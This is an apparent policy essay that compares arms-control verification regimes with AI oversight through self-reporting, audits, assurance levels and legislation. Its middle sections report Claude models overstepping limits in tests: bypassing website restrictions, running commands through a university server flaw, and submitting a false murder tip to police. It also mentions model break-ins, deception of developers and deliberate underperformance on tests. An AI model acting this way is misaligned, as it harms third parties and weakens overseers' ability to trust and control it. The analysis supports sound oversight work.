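In 2013 the Executive Council created a stronger right to inspect sites in Syria. Inspectors were to visit any suspicious site that a member state identified, and the Council couldn't stop them. Nobody invoked this right either. In 2018 the United States and its allies bombed sites they linked to the chemical weapons programme. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) repeats arms control specialist Paul Walker's question of why a government with enough intelligence to choose targets hadn't requested an inspection first.

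The missions that Syria accepted were still useful. The OPCW documented many chemical attacks and identified Syrian forces as responsible for some of them. But it could never confirm that Syria had declared everything, and it now says that the former government continually tried to mislead it. Since President Bashar al-Assad was overthrown in December 2024, inspectors have worked with the new authorities to find what remains of the country's chemical weapons programme.

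### Special inspections under nuclear safeguards

The IAEA can request a special inspection when a state's information and routine visits aren't enough for the agency to do its job. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) counted only two cases, although these inspections should be easier to start because no government has to accuse a rival publicly. Romania asked for one in 1992 to show that it had abandoned the weapons programme of its former dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu. The agency requested the other in North Korea in 1993, and North Korea refused. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists adds that the agency's board had approved the request and that the refusal led to a report to the UN Security Council. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

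The Los Angeles Times reports a higher count of about half a dozen special inspections in the two decades before the Romanian case. Later counts probably omit those visits because they didn't concern suspected hidden material.

The Carnegie Endowment argues that North Korea's refusal made the agency hesitant to ask for special inspections again, even in clear cases such as Syria, where Israel had bombed a suspected reactor in 2007. The agency's board had also decided that special inspections should be rare. According to the Belfer Center, some people concluded that the agency would never need them. The Mail & Guardian's *UN nuclear agency mulls more 'special inspections'* (2010) reports that the agency's chief inspector, Herman Nackaerts, called them "a normal tool" and wanted to lower the threshold for using them.

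An unused right might still deter some violations, since a government planning a secret factory can't be sure that nobody will ask to see it. But giving inspectors deeper access does little good if they almost never use it. If there is a 2 percent chance that someone asks and an 80 percent chance that the inspectors then succeed, the chance of detection is 1.6 percent, and the penalty would have to be more than 61 times the gain from cheating to deter it.

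The Arms Control Association (2021) urged states to establish a precedent for challenge inspections. A new verification system could make some deep inspections routine, using a schedule or a lottery to select sites without implying an accusation. Regulators overseeing companies could do the same. If the law allowed deep inspections only after a formal finding of suspicion, officials might avoid them for fear of losing in court or finding nothing.

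### Lessons for AI

The chemical inspection system is a better precedent for AI oversight than nuclear accounting. Trapp explains that verification by accounting works well for items that are few, easy to detect and made from controlled materials, while chemistry mostly needs risk assessment and spot checks. AI is even less suited to accounting. Removing 8 kg of plutonium from a store leaves it 8 kg short, but copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inventory shows nothing missing. Inspectors can count the chips that run models, but they can't work out from that count how many copies exist or what each copy is doing.

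Several of the chemical rules would work for AI with little change. A law could set a low threshold for declaring a model and a higher one for inspecting it. A developer that had trained one very capable model could stay open to inspection for three years, even if its later models were small. Regulators could visit companies with the staff and computing power to build a dangerous model, as the OPCW visits versatile plants that make nothing on its lists. A ban on, say, building AI systems to attack power grids should apply to every developer, including those below the thresholds.

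The principle behind timeliness goals also applies to AI, but it can require more frequent visits than any inspectorate could make. If a developer could retrain a model to remove its safeguards in two days, inspectors would need to check every two days to notice in time. For changes this fast, a regulator would need continuous records that the developer can't easily alter, or limits on who may retrain the model. Challenge inspections like those used for chemical weapons would also be too slow, because a host with five days could delete a model or send it abroad without anything passing through the gate.

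Chemical thresholds also last much longer than AI thresholds would. A kilogram of sarin is as deadly now as it was in 1997, and the treaty's members rarely need to change the schedules. When they do, they act slowly. After the Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, they took 27 months to add such agents to Schedule 1. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given AI capability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, it would fall about 56-fold in 27 months. An AI agreement should therefore let a technical body adjust the thresholds without a new round of negotiations.

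Managed access may work better for AI than it does for chemicals. A developer could run an agreed test on its own computers and give the inspector only the result, much as a chemical plant can limit an analysis to listed substances. But deciding what the result means is difficult. The OPCW sends samples to at least two laboratories, which should agree on whether a sample contains sarin, while two competent teams could run the same test on an AI model and disagree about whether it is dangerous.

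The OPCW partly separates fact-finding from judgement. Its inspectors establish what happened, and the Executive Council decides whether a state has broken the treaty. AI inspectors could likewise report how a developer trained and tested a model, and leave the choice of tier to a regulator or treaty council. This would protect the inspectors from some political pressure, but it wouldn't guarantee a decision. After investigators blamed Syria for the 2017 chemical attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, the Executive Council couldn't agree on a response.

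## Consultation and self-reporting: what the lighter tiers deliver

Most arms control agreements rely on consultation or self-reporting, or have no verification at all. American state laws on frontier AI also rely mainly on self-reporting. These lighter tiers are cheap and can settle disputes or reveal faults, but they work badly against a party that has something serious to hide and is able to hide it.

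### Consultative commissions

Under a consultation rule, any party may raise a concern, and the other side owes it only an explanation. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow set up joint commissions for these talks, beginning with the Standing Consultative Commission in the 1970s. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, point out that no independent body ruled on disputes. Each government judged the other's compliance, and the two used the commissions to exchange data and look for compromises.

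Most of this work was technical, but a commission could also help two willing governments resolve something close to a violation. START I barred Russia from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Inspectors were supposed to be able to tell a new type from an old one by its appearance, but the RS-24 looked practically identical to the Topol-M. The United States chose not to object. The commission agreed that Russia would mark the launchers with paint and attach a red box to the RS-24's container so that inspectors could tell the missiles apart. The agreement avoided a dispute but let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that the treaty would otherwise have ruled out.

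The United States was much less accommodating about a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide missile defence. American officials raised the inland radar in the commission in 1983. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, but later conceded there that it would do this poorly. Three members of the US Congress visited the site in 1987 and also doubted the Soviet explanation. In September 1989 Moscow agreed to dismantle the radar, after American officials warned that the Senate might not approve START unless it did.

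The argument about one building took six years to settle, but both sides knew which building was in question. The dispute that ended the INF Treaty lacked even that clarity. The United States raised its concerns about a Russian cruise missile in 2013, but the treaty's commission didn't formally discuss them until late 2016, and Washington didn't name the missile until late 2017. It never gave Russia the evidence behind the accusation. Podvig and Woolf are almost certain that Russia knew which missile the Americans meant, and they doubt that either government was still committed to the treaty. More openness might not have saved the treaty, but the secrecy left the commission with little to discuss.

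### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, relies on consultation without much independent evidence, because satellites that can find a radar can't see what is growing in a laboratory. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019) notes that the word "verification" doesn't appear in the treaty.

Article V requires members to consult one another about problems. Article VI lets a member that finds another in breach complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. A 1969 British draft would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks and report to the Council. The United States and the Soviet Union removed this step, so any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself or an ally.

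In 1980 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed that any of them could call a meeting of all members under Article V. Cuba did so in 1997, accusing the United States of spreading an insect that had ravaged Cuba's potato crop. Both governments were satisfied with how the meeting went, but it reached no verdict. In 2022 Russia used Articles V and VI to accuse the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukraine. The Article V consultation did not resolve the dispute, and the Security Council declined to investigate under Article VI.

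Neither article exposed the worst known violation. In 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet Union blamed infected meat, while the United States and Britain suspected a leak from a weapons facility. Private talks between Washington and Moscow resolved little, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation. In the early 1990s, under American and British pressure, President Boris Yeltsin privately admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive weapons programme. The programme broke the treaty from 1975 until 1991. The three governments then arranged visits to one another's sites, but these stopped after three rounds without establishing whether Russia had ended the programme.

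Russia also acknowledged the Soviet violations in its 1992 confidence-building report, the Convention's form of self-reporting. Since 1987, members have been expected to submit yearly forms on matters such as biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine factories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The duty is political, so a member faces no legal penalty for ignoring it, and no international body checks the forms. No more than half the members submitted them in any year up to 2018.

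The low reporting rate also makes a missing report less informative. Suppose that 5 percent of member states are cheating and none of them report. If 95 percent of the honest members report, about half of the missing reports belong to cheats. If only 40 percent of the honest members report, that share falls to about 8 percent, which makes cheats harder to distinguish from honest states that didn't file.

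### Why the inspection protocol failed

In the early 1990s a group of government experts examined 21 ways of verifying the Convention and concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could work. Negotiators then drafted a protocol modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, with declarations, routine visits and short-notice investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the chair's compromise text, and the talks collapsed. The United States argued that the text would harm its pharmaceutical industry, biodefence programme and export controls, and that traditional arms control didn't suit biological weapons.

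The companies reasonably feared losing secrets. Microbes reproduce, so an inspector who took a sample of a valuable strain could in effect take the product. But the draft had confidentiality rules, and chemical companies were already inspected under managed access, so this problem was probably manageable.

Biodefence is harder to protect. A laboratory that develops anthrax vaccines has to keep anthrax, and an inspector who learned what it was working on might learn which diseases the country couldn't yet defend against. Governments also disagree about which research counts as defensive.

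The concern about export controls was more about trade than inspection. Several non-aligned states wanted the protocol to promote scientific and technological cooperation as well as compliance. A country that had passed its inspections could then have argued that nobody had grounds to refuse it equipment or pathogens. The United States wanted to keep its right to refuse because it didn't trust inspections to find a hidden programme.

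That doubt is the most serious of the four objections. A weapons programme can use the same equipment as a vaccine factory and can grow a large stock from a small sample, so inspectors can't rely on counting materials. Britain said as early as 1968 that verification in the usual sense was impossible. A government might think there is a 30 percent chance that a rival has a secret programme. If inspectors would find a real programme 60 percent of the time, a clean inspection should lower that estimate to about 15 percent. If they would find one only 10 percent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 28 percent.

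Nobody knows which figure would have been more accurate. Many states held practice inspections during the negotiations, but these don't seem to have persuaded those opposed to visits. The United States took most of the blame for the collapse, although several other governments had also wanted weak inspections.

Specialists still disagree about what to do. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) describes pathogen lists and facility inspections as increasingly inadequate. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, sees a gap between what is technically possible and what governments find politically feasible and affordable. According to UNIDIR (2023), a working group planned for 2023 to 2026 gave the convention's members their first formal discussion of verification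 in 20 years.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 53 has applied to frontier AI developers in California since January 2026. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explains that the law relies on companies to manage their own risks and disclose how they do it, while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. So far, it has relied much more on the companies than on public verification.

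The law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model above its compute threshold. Developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above its revenue threshold count as large and have extra duties. The law firm ZwillGen and the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describe several of the duties in the table.

| Duty | Who has it | When |
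|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks | Large developers | Update at least yearly |
| Publish a transparency report on a model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | By the release of a new or substantially changed model |
| Send the state an assessment of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
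| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risks | All frontier developers | Always |

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't set a standard for managing such risks. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, developers only have to explain whether and how they manage them. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish if they justify doing so.

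According to the law firm Steptoe, critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of a model, tampering with it or loss of control over it that causes death or injury. A model deceiving its own developer also counts if this makes catastrophe materially more likely, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke deception. California decided that the Hugging Face break-in didn't qualify, probably because it injured nobody and happened during a test. Developers mostly have to report harm that has already happened, but not near misses.

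California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If a developer would gain $10 million by hiding an incident and feared only the fine, the chance of detection would have to exceed 91 percent to deter it. Damage to its reputation would add to the penalty, but the state has no inspectors who routinely look for hidden incidents. The state depends heavily on whistleblowers, and late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*).

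New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes it, the Californian law and a similar Illinois law as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it happened. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The law doesn't take effect until January 2027, so its results are still unknown.

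### System cards and Anthropic's October disclosure

AI companies were publishing safety reports, most familiarly system cards, before these laws required them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers tests for specific dangers, breaches of the company's usage rules and signs that the models might pursue goals of their own. The company chooses most of the tests and decides what to publish. A system card can still include unwelcome findings, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's greater awareness of being tested.

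In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a series of faults that no inspector had found. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models misusing real websites, some of them run by government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives several examples, including a model that exploited a flaw in a university's server to run commands on it and another that submitted a real government form after failing to use a practice copy. None of the published cases seems close to meeting SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so Anthropic probably had no duty under that law to report them.

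In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing sample tasks on random webpages and carrying them out when it submitted a tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. It claimed to remember someone who matched the description, though the page hadn't described a suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that they then found it in their own records and that it had gone to spam without reaching investigators. This is good evidence that Anthropic described the incident accurately. Readers can't check most of the other cases in the same way, because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their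 systems.

The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and notified the police on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Of the 81 days between the tip and the notification, 72 passed before Anthropic discovered the tip, so a deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the other nine. If the state laws had covered the incident, Anthropic would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed New York's 72-hour one.

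To shorten the 72 days, a law would have to make companies look for incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That requirement would cover break-ins like the one at Hugging Face but not a false tip sent through a public form.

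A company that searches its own records can still miss serious incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what its models did, and reported three break-ins during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that in August, while preparing material for METR, the company came across a fourth break-in, from January, in transcripts the search had missed. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

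Preparing for an outside review therefore improved Anthropic's report on itself. But finding the four known break-ins again doesn't prove that the scan was thorough. A scan with an 80 percent chance of catching each serious incident would have a 41 percent chance of catching all four, and one with a 60 percent chance of catching each would have a 13 percent chance. An expert quoted in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that they haven't detected or disclosed, and self-reports can't rule that out.

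### Objections from companies and critics

AI companies worry about having to follow different rules in every state. Anthropic supported SB 53 but would have preferred a federal law to differing state laws, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. So far the differences look manageable, since a company that reports an incident within 72 hours will usually satisfy both California and New York. Conflicting definitions would cause more trouble because lawyers would have to assess each incident under each state's law. A federal law with similar duties would solve this problem, but one that only cancelled the state laws would leave companies with no duty to report.

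Companies also have reason to fear that lawyers will use their reports against them. A nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and the company says the case has no merit. SB 53 offers some protection. According to Steptoe, only the attorney general can enforce the reporting duties, and the state office that receives incident reports isn't allowed to pass trade secrets on to other public bodies. But these provisions don't stop a plaintiff from quoting a published report. A state could keep reports of near misses confidential and publish only the totals, which would probably encourage candour but give the public less to check.

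Critics have almost the opposite worry, that reporting will replace inspection. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after industry lobbying. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that an earlier version would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't require them.

The Biological Weapons Convention gives this criticism some support. Its members adopted the yearly forms in 1986 as an interim measure while many of them waited for a verification system. More than 30 years later, the forms were still their main regular exchange of information about compliance. Wan and colleagues fear that agreements on military AI will also end up relying on voluntary reports that nobody verifies. However, the inspection protocol failed for reasons that had little to do with the forms, and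 abolishing the forms wouldn't have made governments more willing to admit inspectors.

California has been quicker to consider stricter rules. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that the state recommended safety standards and ongoing oversight of developers less than 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53. Light rules can therefore be a step towards stricter ones, though the legislature has not yet acted on the recommendations.

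### When a light tier is enough

Self-reporting is enough when the worst likely failure is modest and reversible. If a shop's chatbot gives customers the wrong refund policy, they will complain, and a regulator can compare the complaints with the company's report. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, and that only its developer has seen, needs more than self-reporting. Neither consultation nor self-reporting could deal with the Soviet weapons programme, which was catastrophic and well hidden.

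Consultation is best for ambiguous conduct that both sides can observe and want to resolve. It also works well alongside stricter tiers, because inspectors and their hosts will always disagree about details.

A regulator that relies on reports for now may want to check them later, so the reports should be specific. An auditor can test a company's statement that it scanned 481 million transcripts and reviewed 9.2 million of them, as long as the company keeps the transcripts and a record of how it searched them, but a statement that it monitors its models carefully is too vague to test.

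The company could also give the regulator a cryptographic hash of its records, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The hash reveals nothing about the records' contents, but an inspector who sees them years later can use it to confirm that they are the same ones. The hash can't show that the records were complete or accurate to begin with. To check that, the inspector would need to compare them with records that someone else holds, such as a cloud provider's logs or a police department's list of tips.

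Rereading transcripts at random is a poor way to check for rare incidents. If an auditor read 3,000 random transcripts and found nothing, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 contained an incident. Among 481 million transcripts, that could still mean hundreds of thousands of incidents. Planting 50 staged incidents and counting how many the company's scan found would be more useful. If it found 40, the scan would seem to catch about 80 percent of incidents like those, so finding four real incidents would suggest that there were about five in total.

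Developers should also have to file a report when they have found nothing. If they report only when something goes wrong, a regulator can't tell a company with no incidents from one that isn't looking.

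## Third-party audits and government examiners inside AI companies

An outside auditor can check whether a company is looking for incidents and whether its reports are true. The audit's value depends largely on what the company lets the auditor see. In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require audits of frontier developers, and six companies promised the White House they would hire external auditors. Members of Congress have also proposed placing government evaluators inside AI companies.

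### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues sort audits of frontier developers into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At each higher level, the auditor has more access and relies less on trusting the developer.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
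| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, computing records, safety documents, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
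| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Every model, record and process, and all relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat or has broken well-studied encryption | Several million dollars a year |

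Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't carry out serious cyberattacks and that the company hasn't secretly trained a stronger one. An AAL-1 auditor could report that a few weeks of tests found no evidence of this ability. An AAL-2 auditor could also repeat some of the developer's tests and confirm that it followed its rules for releasing a model. Neither could rule out a secret model. An AAL-3 auditor could rule out a secret model above an agreed size by comparing the developer's use of computing power with its declared training runs. An AAL-4 auditor could reach the same conclusion even if the developer had tried hard to cheat.

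For a regulator, the biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, because audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes and carelessness, but a company that tries to deceive its auditor has a good chance of succeeding.

An audit can also be accurate about what it covers and still mislead readers about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor might test the company's best-known product while staff use a riskier model internally, or the company might loosen a safety filter after the test. Two components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A company may also protect its public service well but carelessly store its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. Audits at higher levels rule out more of these errors because they cover more of the company.

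Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI because it matches the best current practice, so companies could adopt it immediately. For the most advanced developers, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal. One definition they suggest for this group is companies that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence instead of the company's statements. Cost is a weak objection for companies of this size. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, although the estimates are very uncertain.

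In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. To find a hidden training run, an auditor needs a complete record of what the company's chips have been doing, which is technically hard to keep. AAL-4 also needs hardware that can prove what it has run and logs that nobody can secretly alter. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but marked both dates as uncertain.

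Actual reviews don't always reach the first level. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was too short and too restricted to count as AAL-1. METR's review of Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, but it concentrated on the pace of the company's research.

### Matching assurance to danger

The AALs grade confidence in an audit, not the danger of a system. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible. A model that can design pathogens could also get only an AAL-1 audit while a harmless chatbot gets an AAL-3 audit. A tiered scheme therefore needs a separate rule setting the minimum assurance level for each risk tier.

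Brundage and colleagues do not specify most of that rule. They suggest higher assurance levels where an audit error would do more harm and where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. A regulator could start by requiring no audit for narrow products, AAL-1 for frontier models in general and AAL-2 for the leading developers.

AAL-2 isn't enough for the riskiest models, such as one that could help someone kill thousands of people, because the auditor still assumes that the company is honest. But nobody knows how to perform an AAL-3 audit yet, so a regulator can't order one. Until AAL-3 is feasible, the regulator could require AAL-2 and make up for the remaining doubt by limiting who may use the model.

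### What each kind of access reveals and exposes

Companies often refuse deeper access on security grounds. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines these risks. It was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, and draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. A "high" rating in its access–risk matrix means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. The table shows part of the matrix, and a dash means the paper gives no rating.

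| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with it | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
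| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues describe as indicative. Google, which develops frontier models, supported the project.

Querying a model shows what it does but gives little insight into why. The medium rating for theft reflects the risk that an auditor could use the model's outputs to imitate it. The high rating for bypassing safeguards overstates the danger when a model has been released, because any customer can already try to trick it into ignoring its safety training, and an auditor with the same access adds little risk. An auditor adds more risk when the model is unreleased or the company has switched off its filters.

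Reading a model's internals lets an auditor look for signs that the model is deliberately doing badly on a test, but this access can also expose the weights to theft. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without adequately restricting access to it, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A company can't recall a model once strangers have copied it. Letting auditors work with the weights only on the company's own computers, in an environment that blocks downloads, would greatly reduce the risk of theft.

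The ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access in the matrix, but an auditor may need it to test for hidden abilities. The danger of sabotage is manageable because the auditor can work on a copy separate from the product. However, a copy without safeguards would be especially harmful in the wrong hands, so the company should delete it after the test.

Training records can show that a company reported only its best test results or failed to disclose a training run. They also contain much of the information needed to reproduce the model, so a rival who obtained them would have less need to steal the model itself. Auditors can limit this exposure by examining only a sample of the records, but a company may hide evidence in the rest.

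Staff interviews show how a company makes decisions in practice. A written policy may give the safety team the power to delay a release, but an interview may reveal that managers have overruled the team every time. Hurel and colleagues don't assign interviews a rating. Interviews carry a different risk from data access because an engineer can reveal a valuable technique in one sentence, without transferring a file. Software can't prevent this, so the company has to rely on confidentiality agreements.

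On-site auditors can inspect hardware, compare it with the company's records and notice things that nobody thought to list. This can be safer for the company than sending data out, even though it seems the most intrusive step. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could use monitored devices or work on the company's premises under controlled conditions, much as a company's prospective buyers examine its secrets in "clean rooms". Giving auditors a login to the computing infrastructure is riskier. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk as high both for stolen passwords and for access that continues after the audit ends.

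Better tools could reduce the conflict between audit depth and security. Brundage and colleagues report that the nonprofit OpenMined, working with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested software that lets each side keep its information secret during an evaluation, though only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues also want testing environments to hide the auditor's questions from the company, which could otherwise train its model to pass.

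### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to answer. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

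The researchers dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company has good reason to punish someone who leaks its secrets, but employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may tell an auditor very little. An audit contract could reduce both problems by stating what staff may discuss, and a law could forbid companies to punish them for discussing it with auditors.

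### Audit rules in California and Illinois

Governor Newsom signed two California bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate private auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. Neither law requires developers to get an audit, but Illinois law does.

| Measure | Must developers have an audit? | What it regulates | Main date |
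|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | Which auditors the state recognises as experts | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | Who may audit compliance with state law on AI, and how | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year, for large frontier developers | Developers' safety frameworks and compliance | Audits required from 1 January 2028 |

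*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the SB 813 framework as voluntary. An earlier version gave companies a much stronger reason to take part. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer sued over harm from a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it.

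It was probably wise to drop the presumption, which would have let a developer use a shallow audit to defend itself against victims of a fault the auditor could not have found. But few developers may now volunteer for audits unless insurers or customers ask them to. The state agency running the scheme seems to want more, since in November it recommended continuous independent assessment of all major developers.

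AB 1405 has more detailed rules on independence, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out. Auditors may not have a financial interest that would likely impair their judgement, or review systems they helped build. They also may not staff an audit with anyone who worked on its subject for the company in the previous 12 months.

The rule on auditors moving to a developer is weaker. An earlier version of the law banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only stops them from seeking or accepting one while taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer can therefore audit it leniently and apply the day after finishing. The law's whistleblower rules stop auditors from retaliating against their own employees, but they don't protect a developer's staff who speak to an auditor.

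Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the audit requirement as the law's main advance over California's and New York's. The requirement covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and auditors get access to all materials they reasonably need, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

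The auditor mainly checks whether a developer has obeyed the law and followed its own safety framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this as confirming compliance with the companies' own standards. A developer could therefore pass by writing an undemanding framework and following it. The audit would still be useful, because it is a bad sign when a company breaks its own promises, but Illinois would need a minimum safety standard to catch a company that promises too little.

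### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control that the companies accepted:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use
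- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all the others

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sums up the approach with the same phrase. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

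CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed on deadlines with the White House on 3 December. They are to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they aim for the board committees to have met to review compliance.

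On this timetable, the auditors may start a month before the standards exist. That isn't a serious problem if they spend the month learning how each company works, and they could even help improve the standards. It would be a problem if the companies wrote standards that their auditors had already agreed to certify. A company could also easily meet the dates with a shallow audit, by signing a contract for an AAL-1 review of a single model and truthfully announcing that it had hired an external auditor.

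### Proposals for government evaluators

Three proposals in Congress would give the government a much larger role. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by 4 December 2026.

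Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

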